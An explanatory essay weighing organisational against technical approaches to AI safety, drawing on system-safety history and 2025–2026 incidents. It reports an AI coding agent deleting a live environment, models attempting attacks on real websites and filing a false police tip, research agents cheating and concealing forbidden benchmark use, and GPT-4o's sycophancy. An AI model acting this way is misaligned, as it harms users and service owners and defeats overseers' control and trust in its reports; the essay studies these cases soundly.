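# Organisational and technical approaches to AI harm: safety teams, incident reporting and outside investigators

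## What the dispute is about and who does safety work

People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about where harm comes from and therefore about who has to prevent it. Some put technical work first and argue that developers should build models that behave as intended and surround them with reliable filters and test environments. Others argue that a model's behaviour in use also depends on who deployed it, under what pressure and with whose approval, so companies and public institutions have to change as well as models. The two views overlap, and much of the disagreement is about emphasis. The dispute intensified in 2026, when AI companies disclosed a series of events in which their systems appeared to evade human instructions. The Associated Press, in *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), reported that critics blamed many of these events on security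 lapses at the companies. It also reported a wider fear that AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps on their own, could break away and pursue their own aims.

A small outage at Amazon in December 2025 fits both descriptions. In one region, customers of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud-computing division, lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the outage lasted 13 hours and that Amazon's own AI coding agent, Kiro, caused it. According to those people, GeekWire reports, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". By that account, the AI was at fault, since a competent engineer would not normally repair a running service by deleting it.

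Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It attributed the outage to "user error", meaning misconfigured access controls, and called this "the same issue that could occur with any developer tool". Its remedies included mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems.

These accounts are compatible, since Kiro had permission to delete the environment and used it, but they suggest different fixes. Amazon sells Kiro to its customers, so it had good reason to prefer an explanation that blamed the settings, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. "User error" is also an incomplete organisational explanation, because it doesn't explain why one person's mistake was enough to cause an outage. A senior employee quoted by the Financial Times called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

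The dispute resumed within weeks, over a later series of outages at Amazon. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor and that, according to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause. Whoever records the cause of an incident inside a company also determines whether it is later counted as an AI incident.

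### Technical fixes and sociotechnical systems

A technical fix is a change to a model, its training, its filters or its computing environment whose purpose is to prevent a harm. Correcting Kiro's permissions counts as one, since permissions belong to the computing environment. A rule that a colleague must approve access does not. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, list the main varieties in current use:

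- training or steering a model towards desired behaviour;
- benchmarks and "red teaming", in which testers probe a model for known kinds of failure;
- training on hostile inputs, so that the model copes with them better;
- filters and guardrails that check for unsafe behaviour;
- monitoring after release, and methods for interpreting what a model does.

Kroll and colleagues use the phrase "technical fix" as a criticism, because they think the industry is preoccupied with such measures. The phrase need not be a criticism, since a patch that works is also a technical fix.

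A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, incentives and rules that determine how it behaves in use. Kroll and colleagues use "AI system" to mean the data pipelines, training and test suites, as well as the review and approval procedures, purchasing decisions and staff incentives. A technical fix therefore changes one part of a sociotechnical system, so "technical" and "sociotechnical" are not opposites. The definition is deliberately broad and includes "political-economic forces", so tracing a harm to the sociotechnical system does not by itself show which part to repair. Data & Society, a research organisation, suggests that "sociotechnical" may be among the most misunderstood terms in AI policy, perhaps because so many people in government and industry have adopted it.

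The term "socio-technical" comes from research on coal mining. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, dates the idea to 1949, when he worked at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London and Britain was rebuilding its industry. The newly nationalised mines had more machinery than before, but productivity had not kept pace, and absenteeism averaged 20 per cent. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Institute for fieldwork, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found men working in an unusual way in a new seam, the Haighmoor. Under the usual "longwall" method, managers gave each man a single task and supervisors coordinated the work. In the Haighmoor, largely self-governing groups swapped roles and shifts and needed very little supervision. The men said they had adapted the practice from the days before mechanisation. Trist remembered low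 absenteeism, few accidents and high productivity.

Trist concluded that the same machinery can be run by people organised in different ways. Until then, engineers had designed whatever organisation the equipment seemed to require. Trist proposed treating a workplace as both a social and a technical system, with economic performance and job satisfaction depending on the "goodness of fit" between people and equipment. His evidence could not separate the effects of organisation from those of technology, because better roof control had also made it possible to mine the new seam by a different method. The account is also a founder's recollection three decades later. The Tavistock Institute's *Socio-Technical Systems* page still states the principle as a rule that neither the social nor the technical side can improve at the other's expense, and the Institute now applies it to workplaces where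 people and AI systems share tasks.

Trist was mainly interested in output and satisfaction. Preventing disasters became the work of a separate engineering discipline, system safety, which treats safety as a property of the whole system rather than of its parts.

The idea of safety reached AI by several routes. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) traced it through three research communities, each concerned with a different danger. Researchers in AI safety, as people then used the term, feared human extinction and worked on forecasting and on matching a system's objectives to human values. Researchers in fair machine learning worried about classifiers that treat some groups worse than others, for instance in decisions about detention before trial. Those who worked on robots and self-driving vehicles wanted to prevent physical accidents and borrowed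 verification methods from fields such as aerospace. Andrus and colleagues judged the fairness researchers the most open to criticism from social scientists, and found that AI safety researchers looked at society mainly through the risk of catastrophe. Some of today's misunderstandings probably go back to this division, since people who feared different things all learned to use the word "safety".

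### Misalignment, incidents and near misses

Misalignment, which is model behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, is easy to confuse with harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether a system meets its intent, from safety in the engineering sense, which concerns whether anyone gets hurt, and notes that the intent itself may be harmful. For example, a coding agent that deletes a live service because its operator told it to has caused damage by following instructions.

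Alignment specialists do not claim that their work is sufficient. In July 2026 Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, tried to attack real people's software during a test at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) called alignment "only one measure" against such conduct and said that secure test environments and monitoring were also essential.

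An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted bounds. A near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. One event can be both. On 18 July 2026, another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The Associated Press reports that it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. The false tip never reached the police because it was labelled as spam at the receiving end. Anthropic called the conduct misbehaviour and said it was modifying its training, which is a technical fix.

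Other definitions would classify this case differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes AI incidents in *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* as risks that have materialised. Read strictly, that phrase might exclude the Philadelphia tip. The OECD wanted to help develop a definition that is both precise and adaptable. The need is practical, because two bodies that track the same events under different definitions will publish different totals.

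Much of what outsiders know about a model before anything goes wrong comes from its system card, the safety report its developer publishes with it. The system card typically describes the tests the developer ran and the protections it added. It is the company's own account, and readers can compare it with later events more easily than with the company's internal records.

### The kinds of safety team

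A safety team is any group in an AI company whose job is to find, prevent or respond to harm. These teams vary widely in the work they do and the powers they have. Companies divide the work differently, and one person may do more than one job, so the table shows the usual pattern rather than the rules of any particular firm.

| Kind of team | What it does | What it can usually decide |
|---|---|---|
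| Alignment research | Studies why models depart from their developers' intentions and develops training and monitoring methods to prevent it | What to study and which methods to propose; others decide whether a product uses them |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Measures whether a model could help to cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks | How to test and what the results mean; others decide what to do about them |
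| Pre-release safety review | Weighs the test results and the planned protections before a launch | Whether to recommend release, delay or conditions; executives usually have the last word |
| Trust and safety ("safeguards" at Anthropic) | Deals with misuse of the product and harm to its users, mostly after launch | What happens in individual cases, such as closing an account, within company policy |

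Capability testers study what a model can do, and alignment researchers study what it tends to do. A single test may provide evidence of both. For example, the UK institute asked Mythos 5 to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a piece of data, which is an ordinary test of hacking skill. How the model acted towards a real person outside the exercise then became a question for alignment researchers.

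Safety findings can affect the launch schedule when a model is reviewed before release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said it was delaying a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Associated Press, researchers raised safety concerns and the company announced the delay. A team may be free to raise concerns without having any power to delay a release.

Trust and safety staff work closest to the public. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* describes a team that handles urgent cases around the clock in rotating shifts. Its analysts sort and resolve reports from users and escalations from colleagues, and take charge of cases in which company policy or the law needs careful interpretation. They also study trends across cases to "inform" changes to policy, products, model behaviour or detection. As described, they decide cases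 but only advise on models. The advertisement covers the work OpenAI wants done and doesn't show how often a product manager takes the advice. A company can truthfully report a large safety staff even if few of them have any say over a launch.

### Who carries reports across a company's boundary

Some safety work involves sending information out of a company or finding it from outside. "External reporting analyst" describes the people who do this work but is not a standard job title. These analysts prepare, receive, check or classify reports of AI harm that pass into or out of a company. They work in companies, public agencies and databases, and independent research groups.

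Inside companies, safety work overlaps with trust and safety. A job-board summary of OpenAI's *Child Safety Enforcement Specialist* post lists identifying cases that the company may have a legal duty to report. Another OpenAI vacancy, *Emergency Threat & Law Enforcement Response Specialist*, involves sorting legal demands and emergency requests for data, along with "proactive referrals" about imminent threats of serious physical harm. A referral is a report about a user that a company sends to the police or another authority. These employees can look at conversations and account records that nobody outside the company can reach, and they follow their employer's policies on what to pass on.

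Staff at public agencies and incident databases receive reports, check them as far as they can and sort them into categories, usually without access to the records of the companies involved. An agency may also have an incident of its own to explain, as the UK institute did after its test of Mythos 5.

Independent researchers start from the traces that AI systems leave in public. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found signs that AI agents had made what it called "apparently failed rudimentary hacking attempts" on the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June 2026. Transluce reported its findings to the Canadian government on 28 September, according to the Associated Press. Canadian officials said they knew of reports of suspected agent activity and saw no sign of a breach. Transluce could not confidently link the attempts to OpenAI, though they resembled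 activity it had earlier attributed to the company's agents. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and in contact with the officials.

All three groups were involved in that case, and none could have settled it alone. The researchers had found the traces, the government could examine its own servers, and only OpenAI could search its own logs.

OpenAI appears often in the public record of AI incidents, partly because it has disclosed the most and outsiders have investigated it the most. A company that published little and that no outsider had examined would hardly appear in the record, so the number of known cases at a company is a poor measure of how dangerous its systems are.

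## The argument for organisational safety and the argument for technical fixes

### Accidents in which nothing broke

The argument for organisational safety starts from accidents in which every part did what its designers intended. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, during a restart after routine maintenance. Operators were warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone at the plant believed could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. It did react, and gave off gas. An automatic protection system then shut the route to the flare, which burns off waste gas, to keep liquid from entering the flare. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it, and the blast hit two people working nearby.

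Nancy Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), points out that the relief valves and the protection system had worked as designed. The faults arose earlier. Tests had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody tested it again, even though the change had already led to similar incidents at other Shell sites. Operators without the necessary experience had written the start-up instructions, and no safety engineer had reviewed them. Government inspectors mainly checked that Shell had the right procedures on paper.

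System safety deals with problems of this kind. Aerospace engineers created the discipline in the 1950s for American intercontinental missiles, as Leveson explained in MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*. She argues that because safety belongs to the whole system, it "must be controlled at the system level, not the component level", in a book quoted by the blog post *System safety engineering* (2014). An engineer can test a valve alone to learn whether it closes reliably, but whether closing it is safe depends on what the rest of the plant is doing at that moment.

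Leveson treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person or a computer program, acts on a process, receives feedback and uses a model of the process's current state to decide what to do next. When the model is wrong, sensible decisions can cause an accident. The Moerdijk operators turned up the heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly, and their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was climbing. Managers are controllers too, so Leveson adds three organisational conditions to the control loop: responsibility, authority and accountability. By this reasoning, requiring a safety team to assess a product without giving it the authority to delay that product is a design fault, much like leaving out a sensor.

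The Moerdijk explosion also supports the argument for technical fixes, because more temperature sensors, an emergency stop or control software configured for start-ups might have prevented it. Leveson would accept all of these, and she keeps the traditional concern with broken parts. But she argues that people choose technical protections based on assumptions, and that somebody must have the job of checking whether those assumptions still hold.

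### Six lessons from older disasters

Kroll and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI through six "unlearned lessons". They match each to past disasters and to habits they see in the AI industry.

| Lesson | Accident | What went wrong, by their account | What they see in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations misjudge risk | Space shuttle Challenger, 1986 | A few engineers warned against launching in the cold, but pressure at NASA and a contractor kept the warnings from deciding the matter | Companies treat benchmark scores as safety |
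| Incentives override caution | Boeing 737 MAX crashes | Boeing cited a subsystem's success in a military tanker, and pilots did not learn how it differed in the new aircraft | Companies reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush uses up safety margins | Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet leaders demanded faster reactor construction, and factory quotas pushed a safety test into the night shift | Talk of an "AI race" and rapid release cycles |
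| Nobody wants bad news | Silicon Valley Bank's collapse | A stress test revealed the danger of rising interest rates, and the risk department changed its model's assumptions | Companies sideline research on harms or send it through lawyers and publicists |
| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl | Parts that worked as their designers had imagined interacted in a way nobody had foreseen | Companies leave safety to filters and guard models |
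| Designers pass the blame to operators | Uber's self-driving car, 2018 | The car failed to recognise a person with a bicycle and killed them, and prosecutors charged the safety driver | A "human in the loop" takes on the liability |

These cases show how organisational failings can lead to disaster, but not how often they do. Kroll and colleagues selected accidents, and plenty of companies that rush and dislike bad news never have one, so the table can't be used to estimate how much any one habit raises the risk. The categories also overlap, since Chernobyl appears twice here and Kroll and colleagues use it for the sixth lesson as well. In the Challenger case, a rubber seal failed because it could not cope with cold. A better seal would have saved that flight, but there is still the organisational question of why NASA launched with the seal it had.

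SepsisWatch, a machine-learning program at Duke University Hospital, helps staff catch sepsis, a dangerous condition that is hard to diagnose. Chen and Metcalf describe a study of it in their Data & Society brief, *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2024). The program's designers had modelled physicians' diagnostic skill but had not considered that nurses and technicians would do most of the work of handling the program and interpreting its output. It succeeded partly because those staff invented new ways of working around it, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

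### Who decides what counts as safe

Leveson's method begins with the people concerned listing the losses they want to prevent. This is fairly easy for a chemical plant, because nobody wants an explosion. With AI, people disagree about which losses matter and whose, and a separate, political argument starts from that disagreement.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, made this argument in a 2023 *Science* editorial, "AI safety on whose terms?". According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), they held that the prevailing technical agenda cannot settle what accountability AI companies owe or how to govern a technology that may transform society. They wanted a wider range of people to have a say. Valenzuela and Harding's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) summarises a Stanford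 meeting where Lazar returned to the theme. He said that "safety" is itself a goal someone has to set, and that setting it well takes both deep technical work and an understanding of incentives and power.

Chen and Metcalf give an example of a technical fix that moved harm from a model's users to data workers. OpenAI needed labelled examples to build a filter that would stop GPT-3 from producing toxic language. It hired an outsourcing firm in Kenya, whose poorly paid workers read and labelled material that included sexual abuse and racist hate speech. An evaluation of the model's output alone would have shown a gain in safety.

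The mathematics of technical AI safety can lead to the same conclusion. Suppose a person cares about *n* independent features of the world, and a system optimises a proxy containing only *k* of them. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that, under mild assumptions, enough optimisation makes the outcome arbitrarily bad by the person's standard, because the system sacrifices the missing *n − k* features to gain more of the others. At the Stanford workshop, Hadfield-Menell proposed reading the features as the concerns of different people. On this reading, anyone the designers leave out ends up worse off than before, rather than just missing the benefits. Others at the workshop questioned whether real concerns are independent enough for the proof to apply.

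It is uncertain how much a model changes when more people take part in shaping it. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model, then trained one model on the public's list and another on the company's. The two lists differed significantly, but Valenzuela and Harding report that the models performed equally well and that the one trained on the public's list showed slightly less bias. The political argument is stronger as a claim about who has the right to choose a model's principles than as a claim that participation makes models safer.

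### The case for putting technical work first

No organisation can safely run a model that it cannot make reliable. Even if a company gives its safety staff a veto, protects everyone who speaks up and publishes all its incidents, its model may still follow a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. Good procedures would help people notice the weakness and perhaps withdraw the product, but someone has to change the model or restrict what it can access before the company can safely keep offering the product. Kroll and colleagues partly concede this when they call reliable components necessary but not sufficient.

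The standard ranking of protective measures in workplace safety supports the technical side. Eliminating the hazard comes first, then substituting something less dangerous, then engineering controls such as a guard on a machine. Rules and training rank below these, and protective equipment for the worker comes last, because people forget rules, get tired and cut corners. *Beyond Normal Accidents* gives a simple example of designing out an error, in which colour-coded wires have connectors that fit together in only one way. Leveson's own approach reflects the same preference, and Kroll and colleagues describe redesign that removes a hazard as its gold standard.

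The ranking would place removing a coding agent's power to delete live systems above telling engineers to supervise it carefully. But this supports technical work less than it seems to, because eliminating an AI hazard may mean not deploying the system at all, and only managers or lawmakers can decide that. The ranking also covers only how dependable the measures are, not who will pay for the better ones or insist on them when a launch is due.

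Speed is another reason to prefer technical controls. People cannot read and approve each action of a system that takes thousands of them an hour, but automated limits and monitors can at least work at the system's speed. Research on automation gives a further reason to doubt human oversight. Kroll and colleagues call human backups generally ineffective, because a person who isn't in active control grows complacent and loses track of the situation.

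The AI researcher David Krueger uses the gap in speed to argue for the other side. In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, he contrasted the milliseconds an AI system might need with the weeks colleagues now take to discuss results and decide as an organisation. He said a company that insists on deliberating will put itself at a severe disadvantage, while everyone else gets most of the benefit of its caution. He therefore expects strong pressure to take people out of the process. Machine speed makes automatic controls necessary during operation, but people can still decide beforehand what a system may do, and competition affects that decision.

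### What the automated researchers achieved

Technical work also has measurable results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of this work themselves. Two of the three authors were affiliated with Anthropic, and the agents ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten known kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

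Five agents worked in parallel on each problem. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model, of roughly two to seven billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

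closed fraction = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks. If a method closed 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average would be 0.53 but the geometric mean would be zero, so an agent could not succeed by neglecting one of the tests. The evaluators also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

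For all ten problems, the top-ranked method beat the original model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in nearly every comparison, to simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

The comparison with people is weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. Each researcher had up to eight hours and no chance to revise an idea after seeing it tested. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average. But each winning method was the best of about 150, so luck inflated its score, and Chen and colleagues say the comparison was not direct. They see the result as a sign that agents can produce promising methods on a scale people cannot match,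 and that people can then refine those methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

Monitoring detected cheating by agents in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and these runs were excluded. Some of these agents had concealed a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data. The code reviewer that had to approve each method ran on the same Claude model as the agents, so it may share some of their blind spots.

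The qualification "well-characterized" in the title matters because somebody had already recognised each failure, defined it and built tests for it. The study is good evidence that technical work can quickly reduce a known fault in a model. It doesn't measure whether fixing the fault reduces harm to people, and people still have to choose which faults to test for. The experiment also relied on organisational precautions, implemented in software, that a financial auditor would recognise. The agents could not mark their own work, and they had to describe each method before seeing its result.

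### Vagueness, proof and culture

A common complaint about the organisational side is that "sociotechnical" is too vague to act on, but in *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions*, Chen and Metcalf turn their approach into recommendations for policymakers. Some are definite enough to enforce: stopping the use of AI that has not proved effective in practice, banning AI from decisions about public benefits whatever its accuracy, and requiring a human appeal when an algorithm fails. Others, such as funding research "across a wide range of domains", leave almost everything undecided.

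Leveson's method is more exact. Analysts list the losses and the hazards that could lead to them, draw a diagram of who controls what, look for unsafe control actions, and work out how each might happen. For the Amazon outage described earlier, the loss would be customers' access to a service, and the unsafe action would be the agent's deletion of a live environment. One way this could happen is that an engineer gives the agent broad permissions that no colleague has to approve. Analysts would then identify a technical remedy and an organisational one, and who had to put each in place.

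Lack of proof is a more serious weakness. Kroll and colleagues say that there is little research on whether documentation, one of the most popular measures, makes AI systems any safer, and they warn of "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". Leveson admits that very few scientific studies have compared her method with older ones. The best, in her view, concerned a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, experts using HAZOP, the process industry's usual method of finding hazards, made 436 recommendations but missed a valve problem that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Another expert team, unaware of the fire, then applied her method to the same design. Leveson, who has an obvious interest in promoting her method, presents the result as favourable to it. Even if the method clearly found more hazards in this one design, that would not show that it reduces accidents.

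Organisational safety is hard to evaluate, partly because nobody can observe an accident that a good procedure prevented. The same problem affects technical work, where a higher benchmark score is easy to measure but its connection with harm in the world is often assumed. There is better evidence that technical fixes change a model as intended, but little evidence about how either approach affects harm in use.

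Kroll and colleagues raise a further problem with their own position. They borrow a warning from the sociologist Susan Silbey that a company cannot install a safety culture as if it were an operating system. In experiments, having someone play devil's advocate has had limited effect when the dissent isn't sincere or colleagues regard it as a formality. A company that appoints an official critic without independence, information or influence may merely look more careful. They argue that permission to object is not enough unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat certain objections as decisive.

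Kroll and colleagues' most practical example comes from site reliability engineering, the discipline that large technology firms use to keep online services running. Managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. A service with a target of 99.9 per cent availability, for instance, may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up its budget, launches of new features can be delayed without arguing over each one again. Executives can usually overrule a delay, but must then justify doing so in a written review. The arrangement works partly because companies lose money when their services fail. Where safety runs against a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues expect that pressure will have to come from outside, such as from regulation.

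### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

A case from American health care shows how both sides can be right about the same fault. Hospitals and insurers used an algorithm to select patients with serious health needs for extra care. It used each patient's predicted treatment costs as a measure of how ill they were. But less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Kroll and colleagues note that its developers had been concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of variable was hiding it.

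In a hypothetical example, two patients each have five chronic illnesses. One receives care costing $10,000 a year, and the other, who finds it harder to see a doctor, receives care costing $7,000. A programme admits anyone with a predicted cost above $8,000. If an algorithm predicts both costs perfectly, the programme will admit the first patient and reject the second. Improving the algorithm's accuracy would not help, because its predictions are already correct. If it predicted the number of chronic illnesses instead, the two patients would rank equally.

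In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues, all outside researchers, exposed the real fault. They estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent by their measure.

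Advocates of technical fixes can fairly claim the remedy, since changing the predicted variable removed most of the measured bias and nobody had to reform a hospital's culture first. But the way the mistake was found supports the argument for organisational safety. The algorithm predicted cost, as it was designed to, and the mistake was choosing cost as the target. Outsiders found this by comparing the scores with patients' actual health, and the manufacturer had to be willing to act on their findings. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* makes the general point that the expertise needed to reduce harm often lies outside the companies that develop AI models. No change to the algorithm could address the reasons why less money is spent on Black patients' care.

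### Four questions for each case

General arguments cannot settle how much weight each side deserves, because the answer varies with the accident. Four questions make it possible to compare one case with another:

- What failed? It may have been a model, a filter or a test environment, or every part may have worked while the combination did harm.
- Who knew? Sometimes nobody had the information. Sometimes several people each had a piece of it and nobody connected them, as in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
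- Who could have stopped it? This means a person with the authority to act and enough time to use it, which may exclude the people who gave the warning.
- What would a technical fix alone have changed? If it would have prevented the harm and the company already knew how to make it, the remaining question is why the company had not done so.

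## The flattering GPT-4o update and the testers who were overruled

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Two days later it decided to withdraw the update because the new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some of them said a team at the company had noticed the problem before the launch.

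OpenAI explained the episode twice within a week. In the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users, and promised changes to training, more tests and a choice of personalities for the chatbot. It did not mention that any of its staff had had doubts, so someone who read only this account would have taken the episode for a training error. In the second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, OpenAI described how it had decided to launch the update and admitted that it had overruled some of its expert testers.

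### How user ratings favoured flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek a person's approval at the expense of accuracy or of that person's interests. Compliments are its mildest form. OpenAI said the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had not intended any of this. Fortune pointed out at the time that OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already stated that the assistant exists to "help the user, not flatter them".

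To build a chat model, OpenAI starts with a base model that has learned to predict text and fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. Separate signals may measure whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and engineers decide how much each one counts.

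The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A simplified example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose there are only two signals, and the main one has weight *w*:

total reward = *w* × main signal + (1 − *w*) × user rating

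| Response | Main signal | User rating | Total if *w* = 0.8 | Total if *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

With the higher weight, training favours the candid response. Once *w* falls below two-thirds, it favours the flattering one, even though nobody has asked for flattery and neither signal has changed. The underlying problem is that a thumbs-up records whether someone liked a response when they read it, not whether the advice turned out well.

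OpenAI called this an early assessment. It had also changed the model's memory and used fresher data, and it suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together made the model too flattering. System safety engineers see a similar pattern in accidents where every part works as designed but the interaction between parts causes harm.

OpenAI had relied on user preferences well before April, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and colleagues that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and engineers trained GPT-4o on the users' choices. Early versions trained heavily this way hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two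 models' answers. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

User ratings probably aren't the whole explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of models. It found that all the base models had high rates of one kind of sycophancy, giving up a correct answer under pressure. In one family, SmolLM3, fine-tuning on example answers raised that rate from 24.5 to 53.4 per cent. Excessive validation of the user jumped at the same stage in every family. The findings may not carry over to GPT-4o. If they do, OpenAI could be right about why the April version was worse than its predecessor, but that wouldn't explain the sycophancy already present in the predecessor.

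### What OpenAI knew before the launch

Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update, and the company kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI said that these offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, "generally looked good", especially the ones that tested behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users seeking harmful help, so a model that agreed too much with well-meaning people could pass them all.

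OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving candidate versions to a small share of users and comparing the results. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI judges such tests by ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would score well on measures of approval, so the test was a poor check on HH.

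The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH by hand in what the company calls a "vibe check". One member told the New York Times that the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI's account is milder. It said that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some were more concerned about tone and style, and some had said the model "felt" slightly off. The difference affects how much blame the managers deserve, because a specific warning is harder to dismiss than vague unease. But OpenAI agrees that it knew of the testers' doubts when it decided to release the update, and it said staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while.

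OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the company had not made their work part of its launch checks. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. OpenAI's account does not name the person who made the final decision, and neither do Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

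### A fast withdrawal to an imperfect version

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched the early results over the weekend, and late on Sunday they changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives with a conversation. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the original prompt, which included the instruction to "match the user's vibe". If the text is genuine, the prompt may have made the flattery worse.

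OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. It described GG as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback quickly removed the worst version, but it left hundreds of millions of people with a version OpenAI already knew was flawed.

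The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it probably explains few of these cases. OpenAI and others say it is unclear how far chatbots cause such crises in people who might have become ill anyway.

### Whether testers' doubts can now block a launch

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals alone, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", which reverses the reasoning it had used for HH. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, try some updates on volunteers first and announce even small changes. It did not say who could invoke the new rule, how serious the doubts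 had to be or whether executives could override them.

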